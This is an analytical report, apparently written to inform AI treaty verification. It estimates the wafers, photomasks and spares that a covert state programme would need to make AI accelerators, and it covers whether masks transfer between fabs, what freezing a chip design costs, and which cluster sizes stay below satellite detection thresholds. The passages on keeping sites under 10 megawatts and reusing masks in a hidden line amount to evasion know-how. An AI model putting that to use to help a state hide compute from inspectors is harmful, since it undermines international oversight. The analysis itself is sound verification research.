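### How many wafers does one large training run take?

The computation in a training run is a count of arithmetic operations, and the number of chips follows from how fast each chip can perform them:

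$$n = \frac{C}{P \times U \times T}$$

C is the number of operations in the run, P the chip's peak speed, U the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation) and T the time available in seconds. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for Nvidia's H800, which matches the H100 in peak speed. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations lasting one year takes

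$$n = \frac{10^{26}}{9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 3.16 \times 10^7} \approx 8{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

At a yield of 60 percent, 8,000 H100s come from about 210 wafers.

A run of that size would produce a very capable model. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error.

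In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models were exceptions and used more, perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the original version of Claude Fable 5. He also guessed that newer training methods could produce an equally strong model with about 10²⁶, and that the next, larger generation might take 1.5 × 10²⁷. These are an outsider's estimates, but they suggest that 10²⁶ is a sensible benchmark for a strong model of 2026.

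Regulators also have reason to look at smaller runs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports, from McCandlish's account, that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for regulating large developers. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training at 10²⁴. The table gives the chips and wafers for each, assuming a one-year run at 40 percent utilisation.

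| Operations | H100s | Wafers at 60% yield | Wafers at 30% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 2 | 4 |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 21 | 42 |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 210 | 420 |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 120,000 | 3,200 | 6,400 |

MIRI's own figures imply only 32 H100s for the smallest run, because MIRI assumes each chip works about two and a half times as fast.

Utilisation is the least certain number here. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a widely read scenario of AI progress, assumes 40 percent. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training, partly because the H800 moves data between chips more slowly than the H100. They assume even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning. At 15 percent, the run of 10²⁶ operations would take 21,000 chips and between 570 and 1,100 wafers, which is still no more than a busy fab starts in days.

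A cluster of 8,000 H100s would also be hard to detect by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellite imagery can reliably reveal sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Chips made with an older process use more electricity for the same work, so a cluster of Ascends with equal computing power might well draw more than 10 megawatts.

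### Research and deployment take much more

AI developers use a small part of their computing power for final training runs and most of it for experiments, synthetic training data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of research computing costs at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its rival MiniMax.

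Those shares convert quite directly into chips, because companies mostly pay for computing by the chip-hour. A developer that needs 8,000 H100s for a year for the final run would need about 83,000 in total with OpenAI's proportions, or 35,000 with MiniMax's. Making 35,000 to 83,000 chips would take between 900 and 4,400 wafers at yields of 30 to 60 percent. A stock of 100,000 accelerators is therefore about the right size for a programme that researches and trains one model of 10²⁶ operations a year.

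In practice the chips would arrive gradually. If a hidden fab delivered 100,000 H100s evenly over five years, the average chip would have worked for two and a half years by the end, giving a total of 250,000 chip-years. With OpenAI's proportions, that would be enough for three such models, including the research for each.

A hidden programme might need less research. Denain and Wu point out that a follower can learn from the leader which ideas work and skip many experiments, but the evidence from the three companies they examined is inconclusive, since MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not. The effect could be strong under an agreement that required developers to publish their methods. One participant in the LessWrong discussion concluded that hidden projects would be easier than the designers of one such plan had assumed.

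Deployment could increase the number of chips needed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic probably had over a million. Much of this capacity serves customers, which a secret programme would not have. But it might want to run many copies of its model as automated researchers, and AI 2027 forecasts that leading companies will shift their computing power in that direction. A million chips is a reasonable upper size for such a programme, though that many would be very hard to hide.

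### Dividing wafers by mask life

Each mask prints every wafer once. The number of masks a programme needs is then

$$M = \sum_i \left( \left\lceil \frac{W}{L_i} \right\rceil + s \right)$$

where W is the number of wafers, Lᵢ the life of mask i in wafers and s the number of spare copies. The brackets mean rounding up, since a fab cannot use a fraction of a mask, and the sum runs over all the masks in the set.

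Take the illustrative chip with 60 patterned layers. An optical-only fab needs 100 masks for it, and an EUV fab needs 60, of which 20 are EUV masks. The next table leaves out spares and applies the pessimistic rule of 8,000 wafers per 100,000 H100-equivalents to both fabs, so the programmes print 8,000 and 80,000 wafers. Three pairs of lifetimes cover the evidence:

- Worst case: 5,700 wafers for an optical mask, which is IBM's strict limit for ordinary film in humid air, and 10,000 for an EUV mask that gets dirty often and fails after five cleanings.
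- Cautious: 32,000 wafers for an optical mask, the point at which a bench test ended with the mask still printing well, and 40,000 for an EUV mask.
- Optimistic: 300,000 wafers for an optical mask and 200,000 for an EUV mask.

| Lifetimes | Optical-only fab, 8,000 wafers | EUV fab, 8,000 wafers | Optical-only fab, 80,000 wafers | EUV fab, 80,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 200 masks | 100 masks | 1,500 masks | 760 masks |
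| Cautious | 100 masks | 60 masks | 300 masks | 160 masks |
| Optimistic | 100 masks | 60 masks | 100 masks | 60 masks |

The smaller programme would need more than one mask set only in the worst case. Even then, if the yield were 30 percent instead of 20, H100-sized chips would require only 5,300 wafers, and one set would be enough.

For the larger programme, the lifetime of the optical masks matters most. Depending on that lifetime, an optical-only fab would need between one and fifteen sets. Yield has a smaller effect, but it can matter near a threshold. If the yield of H100-sized chips rose to 60 percent, a million of them would take 26,000 wafers, and under the cautious lifetimes the fab would need one set instead of three.

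The worst case is also unlikely. It applies the shortest life to every optical mask, but the damage IBM measured does not affect layers printed at 248 nanometres. If only the 60 finest masks wore out that quickly and the other 40 lasted, the total of 1,500 would fall to 940. More importantly, IBM's masks hardly changed in dry air. A state that can run a 7-nanometre process can presumably keep its masks dry, so the cautious row is a better guide to what a competent programme would need.

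The wafer counts exclude the test wafers that a fab prints while tuning its process. The fab may also have to revise some of the masks during start-up.

### Spares against accidents

The need to clean masks gives a hidden programme little reason to hold duplicates. At 1,500 wafers a day, a mask would print 8,000 wafers in less than six days and then sit in storage for the rest of the programme. Even 80,000 wafers would take only 53 days.

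The better reason for duplicates is that a mask set cannot make working chips if even one of its masks is ruined. Fabs do not publish their accident rates, so we assume that each mask has a 2 percent chance of being accidentally ruined during the programme. With 100 masks and no spares, the chance of losing at least one is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent. The table shows how quickly spare copies reduce the chance that some layer has no mask left.

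| Chance of ruining a given mask | No spares | One spare of each | Two spares of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 99% | 22% | 1% |

The calculation assumes that accidents are independent and that a spare faces the same risk as the mask in use. A spare in its box should be safer than a mask in use, but a fire or a contaminated storage cabinet could ruin every copy at once.

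One spare of each mask is enough at the lower risk, and two at the higher. Including the working set, an optical-only fab that prints 8,000 wafers would hold 200 or 300 masks, and an EUV fab 120 or 180. At roughly $10 million a set, two spare sets cost $20 million, which is little compared with the cost of equipping a chip factory.

A small programme would therefore need more extra masks because of accidents than because of wear. Without spares, it would eventually need replacements, but probably for only two or three masks out of a hundred.

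### How this compares with Huawei's production

Production runs of AI chips are already larger than a hidden programme would need for 100,000 accelerators. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) reported in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an investigation by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers of the main compute die for Huawei's Ascend 910B.

Huawei also obtained Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at more than 2.9 million. At 80 dies to a wafer, TSMC must have printed at least 36,000 wafers, even if every die worked. CSIS's government sources put the number at more than 2 million dies, which would still require at least 25,000 wafers. The number of mask sets used does not appear to be public, so these figures show the scale of production but not how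 long a mask lasts.

The hidden programme is small compared with this capacity. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to print 7,000 wafers of AI chips a month in 2025, so the programme's 8,000 wafers equal about five weeks of that output. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast that SMIC's total capacity at 7 nanometres and below would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Spread over five years, 8,000 wafers is 133 a month, or 0.2 percent of the forecast capacity. The larger programme, with 80,000 wafers, would use 2 percent.

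Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has reportedly begun 7-nanometre production, and heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. A line of that size could also print the smaller programme's chips in a few months, if its yields were as good as SMIC's.

One published output figure, which cannot be right, would make the programme look smaller still. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce millions of Ascend dies per month. Those wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, and most of those dies would fail. The figure makes sense if it means millions of dies a year.

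### Memory and packaging need masks too

An accelerator contains a logic die and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack usually has a base die under its memory dies to handle communication. The logic die and the stacks sit on an interposer, which Epoch AI describes as usually a passive piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. The logic die, memory die, base die and interposer each have their own pattern, so a programme that made everything itself would need at least four mask sets.

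Nvidia's Blackwell chip has eight memory stacks for two logic dies, or four per die, and the stockpile figures for the Ascend 910C give about the same ratio. At that ratio, 100,000 single-die accelerators need 400,000 stacks. If each stack holds eight memory dies and a wafer yields 400 good ones, assuming dies of about 110 square millimetres, the memory takes 8,000 wafers. Interposers are larger than the logic they carry. If 20 fit on a wafer, they take another 5,000 wafers. Each total is well within the life of one mask set under the cautious lifetimes, and an interposer's wiring is coarse enough for masks that are easier to make and maintain.

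Making the memory would probably be harder than obtaining the masks for it. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues identified HBM as the bottleneck in Huawei's production. They expected SMIC to make more Ascend dies in 2025 than Huawei could equip with memory, and they forecast that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026. The 400,000 stacks that a hidden programme would need are a fifth of that output, while the programme's logic wafers would take up about 1 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity even if SMIC printed them all in one year.

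HBM isn't strictly necessary, however. Huawei reportedly planned to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Epoch AI believes that this version of the 950 uses memory closer to the ordinary low-power kind found in phones and laptops. Its memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the version with HBM. That is suitable for processing a user's input, but it slows down generating the answer, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again and again.

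## Would masks made elsewhere, or before the treaty, work in a hidden fab?

A mask set works properly only in a fab whose scanners, materials and recipes closely match those its pattern was calculated for. A hidden line that copies a working process could probably use masks made for that process, including masks from before the treaty. Masks made for another company's process would probably print badly, and a fab still developing its own process has no final masks yet. The two or three sets that a cautious programme would want for 100,000 accelerators are therefore enough only if the state also has the matching process.

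### Why a mask belongs to a process

The pattern on an advanced mask differs from the one the chip designer drew. A scanner's lens cannot collect all the light that a fine pattern scatters, so corners print rounded, lines end too early, and a line's width depends on its neighbours. Engineers compensate by distorting the mask pattern in advance, a step called optical proximity correction (OPC). They also add bars too thin to print, which make nearby features less sensitive to small errors. The foundry usually does this work. Muldavin (2021), in slides from the American foundry GlobalFoundries, describes refining the customer's shapes "to match our tooling" before the masks are made.

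OPC depends on a model that predicts what a mask will print. *ILILT* (2024), a paper on calculating mask patterns, gives a common form of the optical part:

$$I = \sum_k \alpha_k \, |h_k \otimes M|^2$$

Here, I is the brightness at each point on the wafer and M is the mask pattern. The functions hₖ and the weights αₖ describe how the scanner blurs the pattern, and ⊗ is the operation that applies the blur. In the simplest model of the resist, the film reacts wherever I is above a fixed threshold. Foundries calibrate hₖ and αₖ, which change with the process conditions.

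Real resist is more complicated, so engineers fit that part of the model to measurements. They print a test mask, measure the features on the wafer and adjust the model until it reproduces them (De Bisschop, 2015, *How to make lithography patterns print*). For one process, De Bisschop's team at imec used about 4,000 test structures, though a careful selection of about 150 gave errors only about 10 percent larger. Another model covers etching, which changes the widths again.

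De Bisschop warns that such a model is reliable only for the wafer film stack, resist process, scanner settings and mask type used to calibrate it. If any of these changes, the model becomes less accurate or fails. The mask shop also matters a little, because engineers often let the fitted resist model compensate for small, regular mask-making errors.

EUV masks need other corrections as well. The light strikes the mask at an angle of 6 degrees, so horizontal and vertical lines of equal width on the mask print at different widths. Slight roughness in the scanner's mirrors also scatters light across the image, and the OPC has to allow for it.

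### What happens when the resist changes

Suppose a mask prints two kinds of gap in the resist, both meant to be 40 nanometres wide. One kind sits in a dense row that repeats every 80 nanometres, and the other stands alone. If x is the distance in nanometres from the middle of a gap, let the brightness be

$$I_{\text{dense}} = 0.5 + 0.4\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x}{80}\right), \qquad I_{\text{lone}} = 0.624\, e^{-x^2/1800}$$

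The resist dissolves wherever the brightness exceeds 0.5, so both gaps are 40 nanometres wide. The fab then switches to a resist whose chemical reactions spread further and blur the image. The table shows the new gap widths for two amounts of added blur, first at the old exposure and then with enough extra light to bring the lone gap back to 40 nanometres.

| Added blur (standard deviation) | Extra light | Dense gap | Lone gap |
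|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40.0 nm | 40.0 nm |
| 10 nm | None | 40.0 nm | 36.8 nm |
| 10 nm | 3% | 41.3 nm | 40.0 nm |
| 15 nm | None | 40.0 nm | 31.6 nm |
| 15 nm | 7% | 44.2 nm | 40.0 nm |

With the smaller blur, a little more light nearly solves the problem, but with the larger blur, adding light makes the dense gaps a tenth too wide. A resist that only needed more light would not cause this problem, because a longer exposure would correct every feature equally. New masks are needed when a change affects different features differently and adjusting the scanner cannot compensate.

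Some features fail completely. In an example from De Bisschop, a short trench in a wiring layer of a 20-nanometre chip almost disappeared after etching when the focus was off by 50 nanometres in one direction. A fab with slightly worse focus control than the original could lose such a feature even with a perfect copy of the mask.

### Moving a mask to another scanner

Scanners have other adjustable settings besides brightness. Van Look, Bekaert and colleagues (2008), in *Tool-to-tool optical proximity effect matching*, describe a mask's OPC as containing the optical "fingerprint" of one scanner and process. They measured or simulated how feature widths respond to settings such as lens aperture, illumination shape and dose, then calculated the settings that make a second scanner print like the first. Chipmakers want this matching so that they don't have to develop a new OPC model and buy new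 masks for every machine.

Matching can work even between scanners from different manufacturers. GlobalFoundries used immersion scanners from two suppliers for its 28-nanometre chips, and Nikon reported that its machine, fitted with a specially made illuminator, matched the feature widths printed by a competitor's machine to within specification. In a separate Nikon study, tuning the illumination cut the typical mismatch in width from about 1.5 nanometres to 0.75. Nikon was promoting its own products, and 28-nanometre chips are easier to print than 7-nanometre ones, but these results show that switching scanners does not automatically make a mask useless.

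The layers also have to line up. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, a recent ASML immersion scanner has an alignment error, or overlay, of 1.3 nanometres, and a 7-nanometre chip takes up to 34 patterning steps without EUV, compared with nine with it. When a fab splits one layer across several masks, an alignment error changes the spacing between neighbouring lines. If the second set of lines lands 3 nanometres to one side, gaps meant to be 20 nanometres become 17 and 23.

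Chipmakers can mix ASML's scanners freely because the machines align so well with each other, according to *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share* (Patel and Koch, 2025). With less well-matched machines, a fab may have to print its critical layers on one scanner, or even on the same wafer chuck (the plate that holds the wafer during exposure). A small programme could work within that restriction, although it would then depend entirely on one machine. Printing 100 masks on each of 8,000 wafers takes 800,000 exposures, which a single scanner could complete in about 18 months at 1,500 a day.

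### Copying a process that already works

Existing masks would be easiest to use on a hidden line inside a declared fab. The line can use the same scanners, resist and recipes as the declared production, so a mask that works for one should work for the other. A separate hidden factory would first have to reproduce the whole process, which Intel's experience suggests is hard.

Intel used to let its factories improve equipment and recipes as they took over a process. For its 0.8-micron generation, a reliability problem delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and the factory took about a year to match the yields of the original line. Intel then introduced a method it called "Copy Exactly" for the 0.5-micron generation in the 1990s. Engineers copied everything that might affect the process, including the diameters of pipes and the number of bends in them. They compared the two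 lines at four levels:

- physical inputs such as gas flows and temperatures
- the output of each process step, such as film thickness
- small electrical test structures
- the finished chips

When a measurement did not match, the engineers had to find the cause. They were not supposed to adjust some other setting to compensate, since that could upset something they were not measuring.

Two new factories reached the same yields as the original line. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring, engineers traced it within a week to a typing error in a recipe, because they had so few differences to check. Intel could then move products between its three sites without requalifying them, apart from checking the mask set. This is good evidence that masks made for one line can work in a faithful copy of it.

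The features in those chips were more than ten times as large as the finest ones in a 7-nanometre chip, so a modern copy has much less room for error. Intel's engineers could also audit both lines, and they normally introduced each process change at both within a week. A hidden fab would have less contact with the declared fab it copied. If the declared fab later changed its resist or etching, the hidden one would have to either make the same change, perhaps with revised masks, or keep the old process running by itself.

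In a more recent transfer, this one between two companies, GlobalFoundries (2014) announced that it would license Samsung's 14-nanometre process so that customers could have the same chip made by either company, in South Korea, Texas or New York. The partners set up a system called "fabsync" to keep their factories aligned. Korczynski and Singer, writing for the trade press, quoted an executive involved in the project as saying that supplying one design from two companies without such close collaboration was "just simply impossible" at 14 nanometres. The executive gave the amount of mask correction as one reason.

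The companies shared a design file, which is less demanding than sharing physical masks because each foundry can apply its own OPC to the file and make its own masks. A hidden programme that depended on an existing mask set could not do this, so its process would have to match the original more closely than the two companies' processes had to match each other.

A mask's age matters less than whether the fab can still run the process it was made for. A ten-year-old mask in good condition is usable if the fab has kept the old resist, etching recipes and scanner settings. Changing these can make even a new mask obsolete.

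### Masks from a different process

Masks are much less likely to work if they come from a foundry with a different process. TSMC and SMIC have both made Ascend dies for Huawei, but TSMC's masks would contain corrections for TSMC's process. SMIC could see the distorted shapes on the plates, but it wouldn't know all the conditions they were meant to correct for. It could try to tune its scanners to suit the masks, but it would also have to match TSMC's resist and etching.

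A mask set has to match a fab's process as well as its optics. It is made for a particular sequence of steps, with certain layers split over several plates and alignment marks in certain places. Two processes both called "7-nanometre" may split the same layer differently. The designer has also chosen the transistors and circuit timing to suit one foundry's process, so a chip made in another process could have the right shapes and still run too slowly or fail. An optical fab cannot use any EUV masks in the set.

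Some coarse layers might print well enough, because they have looser tolerances and need less correction. In the illustrative set of 100 optical masks, 60 carry the finest layers. Even if the other 40 worked in the new fab, the programme would still lack most of the masks it needs.

A state that had the design files could calculate new masks for its own process. If the process allowed the same shapes, the state would have to redo the OPC and make new plates. If it did not, engineers would have to redraw parts of the chip. The design files would save the state some work, but the foreign masks themselves would save very little.

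### A fab that is still developing its process

A new fab with no working process to copy needs masks before it can have a final design. Patel and Koch explain that the scanner, the process, the masks and the OPC depend on one another, so engineers normally develop them in sequence. They choose a resist and an etching process, print test wafers, calibrate the OPC model and only then make masks for real circuits. This usually takes many months after the fab accepts a new scanner.

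The first circuit masks seldom work well. Patel and Koch say a fab typically goes through several rounds of OPC and new masks before it has any working circuits to measure. One reason is that OPC models are imperfect even in the fab they were made for. De Bisschop's model for the 20-nanometre wiring layer met its accuracy target for 96 percent of the trench ends used to fit it, but for only 85 percent of those in a separate test set. Engineers look for the weak spots on printed wafers, correct the model or the layout, and order new masks.

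The fab then has to raise its yield by finding out why chips fail and removing the causes. Many of these are dirt or badly adjusted machines, which can be fixed without new masks. Others are errors in the pattern or the circuit design. Correcting those requires new masks, so designers try to confine late corrections to a few wiring layers.

A chip's first mask set may need to be changed even if the manufacturing process is established. In August 2024 Nvidia told investors that it had changed a mask of its Blackwell accelerator to improve the yield, although TSMC had been making chips with similar processes for years. Christopher Progler of Photronics told Semiconductor Engineering that customers now worry more about getting masks quickly than about their price, and that they want greater assurance that the masks will work the first time.

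Chipmakers rarely publish how many revisions they need, so any total for a new fab depends on assumptions. The next table assumes that each round of testing requires new masks for the 60 finest layers, and that the fab then makes a full set of 100 product masks and later revises some of them.

| Start-up | Test rounds | Masks revised later | Total masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1 | 10 | 170 |
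| Average | 3 | 70 | 350 |
| Difficult | 5 | 200 | 600 |

The labels are guesses, but the comparison with production is useful. An optical-only programme of 8,000 wafers would hold 200 or 300 masks, including spares. A new fab might use more than that before it made its first good accelerator. Its demand for masks is highest during this period, before its chip designs are frozen.

How long this would take is also uncertain. Intel received its first high-NA EUV scanner, a new type with a wider aperture, in December 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Intel had shipped laptop processors made with the technology, so the work took less than three years. The machine was unfamiliar, but Intel already had experienced engineers and a working process around it. A hidden fab using older, well-understood scanners would have less trouble with the machines but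 more with everything else. One to three years seems a reasonable guess for a competent state, though a fab without enough expertise could take much longer.

Intel did shorten one part of the work by calibrating its first high-NA OPC models before the new scanner was available, using simulations and exposures from older EUV machines. The masks were ready almost as soon as the scanner was. Patel and Koch call this unusual, since a model without real wafer data is normally inaccurate. The approach depended on Intel's knowledge of closely related machines, which a newcomer would lack.

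### Replaced scanners, changed resists and lost masks

A programme that gets through start-up still has to keep its process stable for years. If a scanner fails permanently, a replacement of the same model may need only careful matching. A different model is riskier, and the fab might need new masks for some of the finest layers. Chinese fabs have less choice of replacement scanners than most. Tom's Hardware reports that Dutch rules require export licences for several models of immersion scanner, and that ASML is not allowed to improve the alignment accuracy of machines already in China.

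Resist is a more regular problem because it usually keeps for only months. A five-year programme needs fresh supplies and depends on the maker not changing the formula. If the maker stops selling that resist, the fab has to find one that behaves almost identically or recalculate some of its masks.

A hidden fab would not have to build its lithography model from nothing. *Data Efficient Lithography Modeling with Transfer Learning and Active Data Selection* (2018) deals with the move from 10-nanometre to 7-nanometre chips, when engineers tried different light sources and resists. It suggests that data from an earlier configuration can reduce the new measurements a model needs, if the change is not fundamental. This would save time, but the fab would still have to replace any mask whose pattern changed.

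Losing a mask has the smallest effect on the process, because a mask shop can make another plate from the same corrected data. The new plate should come from the same type of blank and a similar mask-making process, or its features may differ slightly from the original's. A programme with spares can use one instead, as long as it has checked that the spare prints correctly. If the programme has also lost the corrected data, it has to repeat the OPC for that layer.

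### Will 12-inch masks make the old ones useless?

The planned move to larger masks will not affect existing scanners for many years, if at all. High-NA scanners expose about half the area that earlier EUV machines do in one pass, so they have to print the largest AI chips in two parts and stitch them together. A larger mask would let the scanner expose the full area at once. ASML's technology chief told Reuters that this would raise productivity by 40 percent, according to The Next Web.

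Intel, TSMC and Samsung backed the move from 6-inch to 12-inch masks in joint statements with ASML on 8 September 2026. Joseph Chen (2026), in *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks*, notes that only TSMC gave a schedule. TSMC plans to start high-volume production with high-NA machines in 2030, still using 6-inch masks. That is three years before ASML's target date for production with 12-inch masks. In the meantime, Intel and ASML are developing stitching so that designers can use high-NA machines with 6-inch masks.

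Existing scanners will work only with 6-inch masks unless someone rebuilds them. Patel and Koch say that a 6-by-12-inch mask would require significant changes to the stage that moves the mask and the system that loads it. A fab that keeps its present scanners can therefore keep using its present masks, but it cannot use the larger ones.

A hidden EUV fab could have difficulty using its old masks when it needed another scanner. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, Ezequiel Russell of Micron said that ASML plans a common platform for its future EUV machines and would probably extend a larger mask format to the standard EUV machines too. Companies that could not make large masks might then be unable to use the newest scanners. If those scanners did not also accept 6-inch plates, a hidden EUV programme in the late 2030s could not use its old masks in a new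 machine, however well it had preserved them. An optical-only fab would not face this problem, because the plan covers only EUV scanners.

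## What does a state lose by making one chip design for years?

A chip printed from old masks runs as fast as one made when the design was new, but a state that freezes the design gives up the gains from newer designs. At the latest measured rates of improvement, the best new chips would be about five times as energy-efficient after five years, and a dollar would buy about seven times as much computing. The loss is much smaller for a hidden programme that needs a fixed amount of computing and isn't trying to keep up with anyone.

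### How fast the gap opens

If chips improve by a factor of *r* each year, a design frozen for *t* years falls behind by a factor of *r*ᵗ. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites Epoch AI for a yearly improvement in performance per watt by a factor of 1.6. At that rate, a frozen design would be behind by a factor of about 4 after three years and about 10 after five.

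The 40 percent annual gain in energy efficiency reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) now looks too high. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the figure but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which means growth of only 29 percent a year. Nvidia's chips have improved at closer to the slower rate. The B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of about 32 percent a year.

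The estimated growth in performance per dollar, by contrast, has risen. Scher and Thiergart used a factor of about 1.3 a year, or 30 percent, while Epoch AI now estimates 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent.

| Measure | Yearly factor | Gap after 3 years | Gap after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per watt, as cited in 2024 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 10.5 |
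| Per watt, Epoch AI's 40 percent | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Per watt, doubling in 2.7 years | 1.29 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Per dollar, Epoch AI | 1.49 | 3.3 | 7.3 |

Actual performance per dollar rises in jumps, and it hardly rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. According to Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on the GB300, a 2025 Blackwell chip, bought about 3.6 times as much performance as a dollar spent on the A100 in late 2023. A state that had frozen the A100 design at its launch in 2020 would therefore have been behind by a factor of about 3.6 in performance per dollar after five years, half the factor the trend predicts.

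The price trend is also a poor guide to a hidden programme's costs, because most of the prices include the designer's profit. Epoch AI values Google's chips at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners. On that basis, the TPU v6e gives over three times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB200, partly because Nvidia's price includes its profit. A state that makes its own chips would also avoid paying that profit, though low yields could cancel out the savings.

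### The loss over a whole programme

The gap after five years overstates what the programme loses, because it applies only to the last chips made. The first chips are up to date when they leave the fab, and they also work the longest. Suppose a programme adds the same amount of chip power, in watts, every month for *T* years and runs every chip until the end. If it could renew its design continuously, it would do *R* times as much computing as with a frozen design:

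$$R = \frac{2\left(e^{kT} - 1 - kT\right)}{(kT)^2}, \qquad k = \ln 1.4$$

*R* is 1.4 for a three-year programme and 1.9 for a five-year one. A state that freezes its design for five years therefore loses about half of the computing the programme could have done.

No fab renews its designs continuously. A single new design halfway through the five years would bring 33 percent more computing than keeping the original design throughout, but the programme would need another mask set and another start-up. A state that feared discovery might well decide that the extra computing was not worth it.

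Even these figures hold only if the hidden fab could build the better designs. Epoch AI attributes recent progress mainly to improved architectures, denser transistors and arithmetic with shorter numbers. A fab that cannot get better scanners would gain little from the advances in density, whatever masks it had. Some of the gap therefore comes from the old manufacturing process and would remain even if the state ordered new masks every year.

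### Why a frozen design makes a data centre easier to find

Five thousand H100s draw about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each, according to Scher and Thiergart. They compare this to the consumption of 5,500 American homes and judge it too little to reveal a secret site. They expect small clusters to become even harder to find as the same computing needs less power each year. A state with a frozen design does not get this benefit, because its chips do not become more efficient.

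The next table compares the power that H100s and newer chips need to do the same computing, assuming efficiency improves by 40 percent a year.

| Computing capacity | Frozen H100 design | Chips 3 years newer | Chips 5 years newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 H100-equivalents | 9.6 MW | 3.5 MW | 1.8 MW |
| 30,000 H100-equivalents | 36 MW | 13 MW | 6.7 MW |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 120 MW | 44 MW | 22 MW |

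Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for reliable detection by satellite at 10 megawatts. Freezing the design matters for single sites with between roughly 8,000 and 45,000 H100-equivalents, which would exceed the threshold with the old chips but not with chips five years newer. With either kind of chip, a site with 8,000 H100-equivalents would fall below the threshold and one with 100,000 would exceed it.

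The power figures for H100s are probably low. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) says that less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips, and that cooling takes a large share of the rest. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so the site would need more than 1.4 kilowatts for each one. The extra power also produces heat, and the equipment that removes it can be visible from above, as in the article's satellite image of a Meta data centre, where the cooling equipment is outlined. Older chips have one advantage here, because some H100s can be cooled with air, while some of the newest chips need liquid cooling, which Scher and Thiergart think might be distinctive.

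The state would also need more chips. The speed of a single chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, faster than its efficiency has, because newer chips also draw more power. To match a cluster of chips five years newer, a state would need about ten times as many of its own. Epoch AI finds a slower rise of 36 percent a year for plain 16-bit arithmetic, and at that rate the state would need nearly five times as many. Floor space would grow by a similar factor if each rack held the same number of chips, but by less if the old chips could be packed closer together because they run cooler. The extra chips would also take more wafers, though probably still only a few mask sets.

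### Faults, memory and missing features

A design fault stays in every chip that a fab prints from the same masks. In 1994 Intel had to offer replacements for Pentium processors that sometimes divided incorrectly, at a cost of $475 million. Software can get around many faults by avoiding an instruction or switching off part of the chip, usually with some loss of speed. A fault that makes chips fail after two years of heavy use would be worse, because the fab might have printed most of them before anyone noticed. If the error were in the wiring, a few new masks might fix it, but the state would have to weigh the fault against the risk of ordering them.

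Memory is a problem because the logic die's connection to it is fixed. HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, has twice as many data connections as the HBM3 on the H100, so it cannot simply replace HBM3. If memory makers stopped producing the old type, the programme would need a stockpile or its own production line. A compatible upgrade is sometimes possible, however. Nvidia made the H200 by putting faster and larger memory beside the H100's logic die, and that change alone made the same die worth 39 percent more. In September 2026 the H200 rented for $4.56 an hour and the H100 for $3.28, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*.

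The masks also fix the number formats that a chip can calculate with. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. An H100 can calculate with 8-bit numbers, but unlike Blackwell it has no circuits for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. It can still store a model in 4-bit form and convert the numbers before calculating with them, which saves memory but not calculation. A state should lose less this way in future. Epoch AI found that new formats took three to four years to come into wide use, and in its 2026 overview it saw little or no room to go below 4 bits.

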